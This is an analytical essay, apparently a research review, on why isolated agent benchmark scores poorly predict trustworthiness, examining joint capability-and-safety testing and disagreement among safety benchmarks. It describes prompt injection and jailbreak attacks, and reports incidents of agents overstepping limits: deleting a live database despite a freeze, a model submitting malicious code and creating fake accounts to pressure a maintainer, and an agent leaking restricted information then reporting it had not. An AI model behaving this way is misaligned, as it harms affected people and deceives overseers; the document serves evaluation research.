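# Why separate benchmark scores do not show whether an AI agent can be trusted, and what could replace them

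## What a benchmark score says and what people infer from it

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act through tools over several steps. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only produces text by itself. When software lets it run commands, open web pages or send email, and feeds the results back to it until it finishes, it can repair a program or book a flight. People who build or buy agents want to know how capable they are and whether to trust them. Much of the public evidence on both comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them.

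### Agents, scaffolds and trajectories

A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns a model into an agent. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research institute Epoch AI's coding tests, describes a simple one. The model takes an action, receives the output and a reminder of how much text it may still use, and then takes the next action. It has one tool for running commands and two for editing files. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded this scaffold, the test environments and the limits on text, and the models it retested scored significantly higher.

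Web search scores depend on the setup in the same way. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on a search benchmark as a single agent and 93.3 when several agents worked together. The setup can also determine which model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked a prompt, Anthropic's own apps passed it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal, and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus. A score therefore describes a model and its scaffold together, which is also how Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines what an agent test measures.

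Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, a step-by-step record of the agent's commands, page visits, reasoning and messages. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the test environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

### From a run to a number

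For coding, the best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives a written description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed. The agent edits the code, and the evaluator runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set failed on the old code and should pass if the repair works. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the repair broke nothing else. The agent gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems solved. When *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the original, larger set of 2,294 problems, the best model solved 1.96% of them. By early 2026, the leading score on the Verified set had reached 80.9%.

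BrowseComp is a similar benchmark for web search. People wrote its 1,266 questions to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). The agent searches the web for as long as its scaffold allows and submits an answer. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether that answer matches the reference, as *BrowseMaster* (2025) does. The score is the share of correct answers.

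The safety benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an agent reads and meant to redirect what it does. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, with no formal way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* has four simulated settings (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill found in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

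Code then checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to produce three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker gets what he wanted. In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

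In all three benchmarks, the score depends on how the run ended, so two agents that reach the same end by very different routes get the same score.

### Three kinds of single score

People rank agents by a single number, but that number may come from quite different calculations. The simplest is the success rate on one benchmark, such as the 85% in the coding example.

Another kind of score is an average over several benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each counting for 25%. In the coding category, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the whole index and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%. A model that gains ten points on FrontierCode therefore gains 1.5 points on the index,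 if its other results stay the same. One of the nine evaluations, a test of office automation, measures whether the agent follows rules as well as how skilled it is. The agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule, however much of the work it finished.

A capability index estimates a single underlying ability from a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks. The index uses a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Unlike an average, it does not require every model to have been tested on every benchmark, and results on four are enough. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability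 useful across many tasks. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

### Precision and construct validity

Suppose an agent solves 45 of 50 tasks. Its success rate is 90%, but a different 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For a success rate p on n tasks, a standard choice is the Wilson interval:

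(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the range is about 79% to 96%. If one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the agent's true success rate on tasks of that kind. The range narrows with more tasks. For 450 successes in 500, it is about 87% to 92%.

This matters for rankings because the gaps between leading agents are often small. In June 2026, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* also reported results on APEX-Agents, the company's benchmark of professional work. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 49.6% ± 3.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 45.0% ± 4.1%. The two ranges overlap, so those figures alone are weak evidence about which agent is better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model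 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An interval covers only sampling error, so a score can be very precise and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers use a term from psychological testing, construct validity, for the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon (say, mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for it (school word problems), the metric (whether the answer matches exactly) and the claim made about the phenomenon. A weakness in any of these undermines the claim. Of the benchmarks that defined the phenomenon they measured, almost half used a contested definition, and Bean and colleagues' examples include "harmlessness".

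Faulty tests lower models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and memorised answers raise them, but neither has much to do with programming skill. OpenAI, which had assembled the benchmark's 500 problems, audited 138 that one of its models did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or problem description in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix using any other name failed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems, which meant the models had seen this material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) raises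 a related worry about BrowseComp, whose questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs.

Safety scores are ambiguous too. An agent can have a low attack success rate because it ignored the planted instruction, or because it tried to follow the instruction and failed, as Debenedetti and colleagues saw among weaker models. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests, such as ordering a forged passport. It scores how much of each harmful task an agent completes, records refusals separately, and includes a harmless counterpart for every task, so that evaluators can tell unwillingness from inability.

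### From scores to trust

Benchmark results have consequences outside research papers. OpenAI says that accurately measuring its models' capabilities is important for decisions about deployment and safety. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities. Capability is also only part of an agent's trustworthiness, which is how far people can rely on it to do the task, keep within its permissions and avoid harm where they deploy it, although studies divide this up differently.

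Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, erasing records for more than a thousand users, during a freeze on code changes and despite instructions to get human approval first. They use the term "benchmark islands" for benchmarks that each test one capability or risk separately. They argue that high scores on such benchmarks can create false confidence, because each one tests how an agent copes with a single pressure, while real failures often come from several pressures together. They also argue that trustworthiness is a property of the whole deployed system, including its prompts, tools and safeguards, and cannot be judged from the model alone.

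To see what the step from scores to trust involves, take an invented case. A firm is thinking of letting an agent run its accounts inbox. The agent would read invoices, look up suppliers on the web, repair the script that matches invoices to orders, and make payments. The seller reports 85% on SWE-bench Verified, 88% on BrowseComp and an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and rolls the three into one overall grade. If the firm concludes from that grade that it can trust the agent with the inbox, it relies on five premises:

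1. Each score measures what its name says. The 85% reflects skill at repairing software, and the 2% reflects resistance to planted instructions.
2. Behaviour tested apart carries over to behaviour under several demands at once. An agent that searches well in one test and resists planted instructions in another will manage both when a supplier's web page contains such an instruction and a payment is due.
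3. The average represents what the agent will do next time. If it handles most invoices correctly, it will handle this one correctly, and will do so again if the same invoice arrives with slightly different wording.
4. Different scores can be added. Some number of extra points for coding makes up for a point lost on security, and the overall grade has that rate of exchange about right.
5. The test tasks resemble the work. The firm's invoices, suppliers and attackers are enough like the ones in the benchmarks for the results to apply.

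A reader may accept some of these and reject others. Someone might think that AgentDojo measures resistance to prompt injection very well and still doubt that its simulated bank resembles a real accounts department. Not every use of a score needs all five. A developer who wants to know whether this year's model repairs Python code better than last year's needs only a valid coding test with enough tasks. A buyer who reads the seller's three results separately and ignores the overall grade need not assume that coding points can make up for security points, but must still assume that the agent will behave in the inbox as it did in the tests.

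## What is missed when capabilities are tested one at a time

The firm in the example has a score from each of three benchmarks, but an agent handling its inbox will face all three demands together. The firm can calculate part of what the scores imply about the agent's performance on the combined task.

### What two separate rates allow

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and follows the rules on 90 of the same 100. The two scores show only that it did both on somewhere between 70 and 80 tasks. The number is 80 if all 10 tasks on which it broke a rule are among the 20 it didn't complete, and 70 if none of them are. In general, for a completion rate c and a compliance rate r on the same tasks, the share on which the agent did both lies between c + r − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of c and r. Multiplying the two rates gives 72%, but that assumes that whether the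 agent completes a task is unrelated to whether it follows the rules on it.

The ten-point range matters because at one end no completed task broke a rule, while at the other one in eight did. Those are the failures a firm is least likely to notice, because the work looks finished. The range also widens with the number of demands. An agent that meets each of five demands 95% of the time may meet all five on between 75% and 95% of tasks.

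If the two rates come from different tasks, they set no bound on how often the agent will both finish a task and obey the rules. An agent might complete 80% of a set of coding problems and obey the rules on 90% of a set of payment requests, yet fail every invoice that requires both, perhaps because it follows the rules only when they do not prevent it from finishing. It might also handle every such invoice correctly. To predict which will happen, the firm has to make an assumption about how the two behaviours combine, because the separate scores do not show this.

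### Gaps in what benchmarks cover

Qi and colleagues call current benchmarks "capability-isolated", because each tests coding, planning, hallucination or safety separately; "environment-simplified", because their tools work cleanly, while real tools are slow, noisy and liable to set off further failures; and "socially decontextualised", because they leave out delegation, manipulation and the fact that some mistakes have far worse consequences than others. The last two faults make a test unlike real work, but even a perfectly realistic coding test could be capability-isolated.

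To support the charges, they audited seven benchmarks, including SWE-bench and AgentDojo, on eight dimensions. They rated each dimension as a main target of the benchmark, partly covered, or hardly covered. Of the 56 ratings, 11 were main target, 11 partly covered and 34 hardly covered. Operational constraints, social context and the severity of consequences were covered least. None of the benchmarks mainly targets any of these three, and none covers social context even partly. AgentDojo has the broadest coverage, at least partly covering six of the eight dimensions.

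The marks are the audit's weak point. Qi and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the dimensions, assigned the marks by what they call "qualitative expert assessment", and then proposed their own framework to fill the gaps. They describe the audit as illustrative, which seems right.

A second audit, *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion with a more explicit scoring rule. It rates fifteen benchmarks on six axes, giving 2 if a benchmark directly scores a behaviour, 1 if it exercises the behaviour without isolating it, and 0 otherwise. Nine benchmarks got a 2 for tool execution, but only one did for memory and none did for efficiency. As in the first audit, the scores are the judgement of the people making the argument. The two audits share only four benchmarks (counting SWE-bench and its Verified version as one) and use different axes, so the individual scores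 in one cannot be used to check those in the other. In both, most benchmarks concentrate on whether the agent can finish the job with its tools.

An empty cell in an audit means that nobody measured a behaviour, not that agents fail at it. For some gaps, there is separate evidence that the missing behaviour matters. SWE-bench Verified does not test whether an agent asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report an experiment on a version of the benchmark with under-specified problems, in which a scaffold that asked questions when uncertain raised the share of problems solved from 61.2% to 69.4%. Efficiency is another example. The best agent on OSWorld, a test of computer use, scored 42.5% by the usual rule and 17.4% by a stricter one that also counted efficiency.

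### Scoring both demands in one run

Tests that make two demands in the same run give better evidence on whether behaviours carry over. AgentDojo is close to a controlled experiment, because the user's tasks are the same with and without an attack. Its figure for utility under attack measures how often an agent both finishes the task and avoids harmful side effects. According to Mazaheri and Mazaheri, targeted attacks succeeded in 56.3% of cases against a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 and in 7.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's utility was still about 11 percentage points lower under attack than without one. Successful attacks can hardly account for all of that loss, so it seems that some tasks went wrong even when the attack failed, which neither a plain utility test nor an attack success rate would have shown.

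*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) adds rules to ordinary office work on the web. It has 375 tasks and 3,057 rules, set in a code-hosting site, the back office of an online shop and a customer database. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, and another requires it to keep new code repositories private even if the user wants them public. The agent can see the rules throughout the run. The usual completion rate counts every finished task, while "completion under policy" counts only those finished without breaking a rule.

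On average, three agents completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% within policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The gap varied widely between agents. Agent Workflow Memory completed the most tasks, about 34%, but only 20% within policy, and it failed 37 times to get consent that a rule required. WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% within policy. Levy and colleagues attributed this smaller gap to incompetence, since the agent seldom got far enough for a rule to apply.

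They also grouped the tasks by how many rules were active. Plain completion hardly changed between groups, but completion under policy fell from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with five or more. Adding rules would cause a fall of this kind even if the rules did not interfere with each other, though they may. For example, an agent that follows any single rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of five rules only 59% of the time. The result does show that a success rate measured under one rule is a poor guide to work with many rules. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

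Later tests of newer models find the same kind of gap. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks involving websites, Android phones, a simulated household robot and a simulated robot arm. A language model rewrote ordinary tasks so that carrying them out could cause harm, for example by exposing confidential data. The tasks involve no attacker and no malicious instructions. For each agent, the paper reports how many runs were successful and safe, successful but unsafe, failed but safe, and failed and unsafe.

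No agent was both successful and safe in more than 35.19% of runs. As a planner for the household robot, GPT-5 completed 65.8% of tasks, the most of the five models tested, but 41.0% of its runs were successful and unsafe. RoboBrain2.0, a model built for robots, had the highest safety rate. A version of Qwen3-VL was most often both successful and safe, though it led on neither measure alone and beat GPT-5 by only about one point. On phones, the safety rate was the misleading score. An old version of GPT-4 was safe in 79.2% of runs, but most of those were runs in which it failed the task (60% of all runs). Li and colleagues describe the phone safety figures as inflated for this reason.

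In the same benchmark's robot-arm tests, most kinds of added hazard lowered the completion rate compared with the original hazard-free tasks, so even the basic ability to complete tasks did not fully carry over. In the household tests, the Qwen3-VL model met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a task but only 9% of those that applied along the way. A test that checks only the final state would have passed most of that behaviour. The tasks were deliberately hazardous, so these rates do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. GPT-5 also both wrote the tasks and was one of the judges.

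Benchmarks published since then have tended to include a joint score. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which has agents work through aircraft emergency procedures, counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches every goal and respects every safety constraint throughout. It reports safe but incomplete runs separately, so an agent cannot succeed by doing nothing. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, 165 tasks forbid certain actions or protect certain data. The model with the highest rate of compliance with these limits, 95.2%, ranked 14th overall. According to the benchmark's documentation, this should not be read as proof that safety makes agents less useful, and one model's ranking could not prove that. But the result does show that a compliance rate alone is a poor measure of how well an agent gets work done.

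### Stating a rule and keeping it

Qi and colleagues cite a case in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database. The agent's job was to change code, but it had been told not to do so without approval. A coding benchmark like SWE-bench would have missed the problem because it includes no such instruction, and a refusal benchmark like AgentHarm would have missed it because nobody had asked for anything malicious. The agent failed by using an ordinary coding ability when the user had forbidden it. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that the two demands can arise together in real use.

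The other incident took place during a test in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

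In a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and compared what the model did with what it said. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the runs, it also often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

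In many of these situations, the model would have scored well on a questionnaire about whether such attacks are harmful. That score would have accurately measured what the model can recognise, but it would have poorly predicted what the model did when it had a goal and the means to reach it. The conditions were much more permissive than in normal deployment, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer would see anything similar. But the gap between judgement and conduct appeared again in the simulated versions, so it does not depend on the internet connection.

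### Separate scores and separate tests

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea argue that evaluators should still assess capability and safety separately. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a June 2026 report on the institutes' joint test, Baek, Noh and colleagues call the two "distinct axes" and give three reasons. An agent can finish a task and mishandle private data on the way. An agent that fails early may look safe because it never reached the point where it could leak anything. An overcautious agent may score badly for reasons unrelated to data safety. A combined score makes these cases hard to tell apart. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which describes an earlier test by a wider group of countries, also recommends going beyond pass or fail so that reviewers can separate capability problems from safety problems.

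The two institutes' method was closer to joint testing than their wording suggests. In one of their 12 scenarios, an assistant agent has to arrange a follow-up meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the last one. The meeting notes also mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing that company. A language model judged the same run for both correctness and safety. The correctness criteria covered the invitation, the summary and an internal reminder about the lawsuit, and the safety criteria covered whether any internal remarks reached the outsiders. If the agent never took the step that a safety criterion concerned, the judge marked that criterion "not applicable", so the agent got no credit for it.

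Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on each scenario, using its own independently built software. Every run was scored for both correctness and safety, so the institutes could also report how often a run was both entirely correct and entirely safe. The table shows some of these joint rates alongside those from the household tests of Li and colleagues. The last column gives the range of joint rates that would be possible given the two separate rates.

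| Test and model | Completed or fully correct | Safe | Both | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot, GPT-5 | 65.8% | 30.4% | 24.8% | 0–30.4% |
| Household robot, RoboBrain2.0 | 55.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 0–36.0% |
| Korean scenarios, Model A | 71.4% | 46.4% | 21.4% | 17.9–46.4% |
| Korean scenarios, Model B | 74.5% | 60.0% | 36.4% | 34.5–60.0% |
| Singaporean scenarios, Model B | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

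*The last three rows come from the Singapore institute's runs, as reported by Baek and colleagues.*

In the household tests, GPT-5 was both correct and safe more often than the 20% obtained by multiplying its two separate rates. On the Korean scenarios, Models A and B were both correct and safe less often than multiplication predicts, and came close to the lowest rate mathematically possible. This difference is probably partly due to the mix of scenarios. In a Korean scenario about reporting security flaws, all three models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of runs were fully safe. The separate rates alone could not have shown whether the combined rate would be above or below the multiplied figure. The exception is the last row, where the safety rate is perfect, so the combined rate must equal the correctness rate.

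The joint rates also have weaknesses. On the same Singaporean scenarios, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of the Singapore institute's runs but only 35.0% of the Korean institute's, although the two institutes had agreed on the criteria. The judging is also imperfect. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs, and in the earlier international exercise two judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time.

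Reading the runs revealed problems that neither score showed. In one refund case, the agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on his account, then listed them in its reply and reported that it had not disclosed them. As with Mythos 5, the agent's statements were a poor guide to its actions. Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent sent.

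So the institutes' argument is a good reason not to merge two scores, but not a reason to avoid testing two behaviours in the same run. An evaluator can score the behaviours separately and still show how they combine, provided it publishes the joint rate or the results of each run, not just two averages. Separate tests don't collect that information, and later analysis can't recover it.

Separate tests still have practical advantages, since they cost less than combined tests and when an agent fails one, it is fairly clear what went wrong. Testing every combination of demands is also impossible, because just ten demands that may each be present or absent make 1,024 situations. Evaluators will have to choose the combinations that matter most for a given job, and buyers will still have to infer how an agent behaves in the others from its scores in different settings. That inference is risky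 even between tests that both claim to measure safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that four such benchmarks ranked twelve models in the same order.

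## Whether safety is one measurable quantity

The firm's first premise was that each score measures the property it is named after, which is hardest to justify for safety. Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others. If safety worked the same way, a buyer could treat a good result on any sound safety benchmark as evidence of good results on the rest. Researchers can check whether it does by running the same models on several safety benchmarks and comparing the rankings.

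### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues (the team that surveyed safety benchmarks, not the one behind BeSafe-Bench) did this with twelve models in May 2026. They used 50 AgentHarm tasks, which are malicious requests from the user, and 250 AgentDojo cases, in which instructions are planted in the agent's data. They also ran 50 cases from InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that tests prompt injection in a simpler way. It gives the agent a single tampered tool result and checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. They used the stronger of two InjecAgent attack settings because the ordinary one fooled hardly any models.

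The fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to reach an ordinary performance target, without any attacker or malicious request. Each of the 40 scenarios has one version in which the agent is ordered to achieve the outcome and another in which it only has an incentive to do so. A panel of language models rates how serious any violation was.

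| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

*Seven of the twelve models in Li and colleagues' comparison. Higher figures are less safe.*

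In these results, which model looks safest depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 did almost nothing harmful when users asked it to, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest constraints on ODCV-Bench but tied for the worst result on AgentDojo.

### Kendall's W

To measure how far the four rankings agreed overall, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. One ranks the models on each benchmark, with 1 for the safest, and adds up each model's ranks. Four identical rankings of eleven models would give totals of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44. If the rankings cancelled out completely, every model would total 24. W measures how widely the totals spread around that average:

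W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. For four rankings of eleven models, the largest possible S is 1,760, so W is S divided by 1,760. Li and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick, which had no AgentHarm result, and got W = 0.10.

The usual significance test compares m(n − 1)W = 4 × 10 × 0.10 = 4.0 with a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Unrelated rankings would produce a value at least that large about 94% of the time, so this result is not evidence of agreement.

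A W of 0.10 is lower than chance would usually produce, so it is not evidence of slight agreement. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of benchmarks, here four. Unrelated rankings would have an average correlation of about zero, which corresponds to W = 0.25. A W of 0.10 implies an average of about −0.2, so if anything the benchmarks tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

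### Doubts about the result

InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to this comparison. Ten of the eleven ranked models scored 0% on it, and Grok 4.20 differed by one case out of 50. Recalculating W from the published scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. The calculation gives the published 0.10 only if all eleven models are treated as tied on InjecAgent, which leaves three rankings instead of four.

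AgentHarm does not separate the models well either. Apart from Grok 4.20, the ranked models scored between 4% and 20%, and with only 50 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 (1% to 13%) overlaps the one for Kimi K2.5 (11% to 33%). Much of the order among those ten models could be noise, which would make agreement between the benchmarks harder to detect. GPT-5.4 also judged the AgentHarm runs, including its own. With so few models, the study could easily have missed moderate agreement. The result is consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent things, as Li and colleagues say, but failing to find agreement does not establish independence.

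A more serious problem is that the AgentDojo column may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. But Debenedetti and colleagues describe the security function in the original benchmark as checking whether the attacker's goal has been met, so subtracting the score from one would give the share of attacks that failed. The mistake would be easy to make, because documentation for a later version of the benchmark, with the same five sets of tasks, describes security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and in the same line calls it the attack success rate.

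If the column is inverted, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack, and Grok 4.20 gave in to 60% of them. Other tests fit this better than the published figures:

- The same documentation reports a success rate of 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model.
- In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded at the first attempt in at most 2.2% of cases against any of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.
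- *AgentDyn* (2026) tried three template attacks in a different set of environments, and none succeeded more than 5% of the time against GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), where language models devised the attacks over several turns, about 8% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% against GPT-5.4.

Li and colleagues say the 100% scores reflect real vulnerability, because models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's separate task sets. But the rankings would agree just as well if the scores in every set were inverted. Llama 4 Maverick's results are harder to reconcile with an inversion. It was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent, but inverting the AgentDojo column would make it one of the more resistant models there, with 8% of attacks succeeding. The inversion is therefore strongly suspected but not established, and checking the run logs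 should settle the question.

The headline finding depends heavily on the answer. If the AgentDojo column is reversed, W rises to about 0.56 after correcting for ties, a value that unrelated rankings would reach only about 1% of the time. Most of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the average rank correlation between AgentHarm, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench would be only about 0.2. The most striking reversals in the table may therefore be false, but even then the other ten models would not rank consistently on a single scale of safety.

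### A larger comparison

Better evidence comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each was safe, so the benchmark tests whether the model can recognize danger, not how it acts.

The models' rankings differed a lot between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the second worst on InjecAgent, and the worst on R-Judge for recognising harmless records as harmless. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues looked for underlying factors that might explain the scores and found none they could support, though they note that 18 models are too few to settle the question.

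Their early results also show that a small comparison can mislead. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

One association that held up was between AgentHarm scores and results on a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for performance on two exams of knowledge and reasoning. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97), but the result suggests that AgentHarm measures how readily a model goes along with harmful requests, and that this carries over to another test. The corresponding correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional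 scenarios was only +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. These results give much more support for using AgentHarm as a measure of compliance with harmful requests than as a measure of safety in general.

### Six choices in designing a safety test

Why would safety benchmarks disagree? Li and colleagues classify them on six axes, each of which is a choice that the designer has to make:

1. Where the pressure to misbehave comes from. It may be a malicious user, planted content, the incentives in the task, the model's own tendencies or other agents.
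2. How realistic the environment is, from stored records to live websites.
3. How much the agent can do, from writing text to planning over long periods with a memory.
4. How the evaluator scores the run, whether by fixed rules, a language model, human-written criteria or a mixture.
5. Whether the score concerns a single action, the outcome of a whole task, a pattern over many scenarios or an underlying disposition.
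6. Whether the benchmark also measures how useful the agent is.

An agent's safety ranking could depend on where harmful instructions come from, whether the test measures intentions or outcomes, and which tools the agent can use. A developer can train a model to refuse malicious users without making it better at ignoring instructions on a web page. An agent that plans something harmful but fails to carry it out passes a test of outcomes, even though it would fail a test of intentions. A model that is harmless when it can only write text may be dangerous with access to a command line.

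The axes don't explain everything, though. AgentDojo and InjecAgent match on four of the six. Both plant instructions in the environment, give the agent a limited set of tools, score by fixed rules and look at single actions. By this reasoning they should agree more than most pairs, yet the published scores for GPT-5.4 are 100% on one and 0% on the other. This is another reason to doubt the AgentDojo column. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the axes show which pairs are likely to disagree, but not by how much. Their experiment also can't show which difference matters, because the four benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

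Rankings can differ even among tests of the same kind of risk. Four of AgentDojo's five task sets ranked models very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, but these sets share a scoring method and, by default, a single attack. *Adaptive Adversaries* varied the scenarios more. When the attacker sought a secret from the agent's session, it succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the attacker relied on invented authority, it succeeded in none of 60 attempts against Opus but 26 times against Gemini. Both differences had also appeared in an earlier, smaller round, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

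An agent's measured security also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* replaced AgentDojo's fixed goals with ones close to the user's task, so that a successful attack led the agent to a wrong result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had looked equally secure against the fixed attacks, but first-attempt success rose from 0.8% to 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.7% to 3.4% against Claude Opus 5. For the firm with the accounts inbox, the 2% on AgentDojo is evidence about the attacks in the benchmark, and a fraudster who changes one digit of a supplier's account number may succeed much more often.

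### Benchmarks that measure only safety

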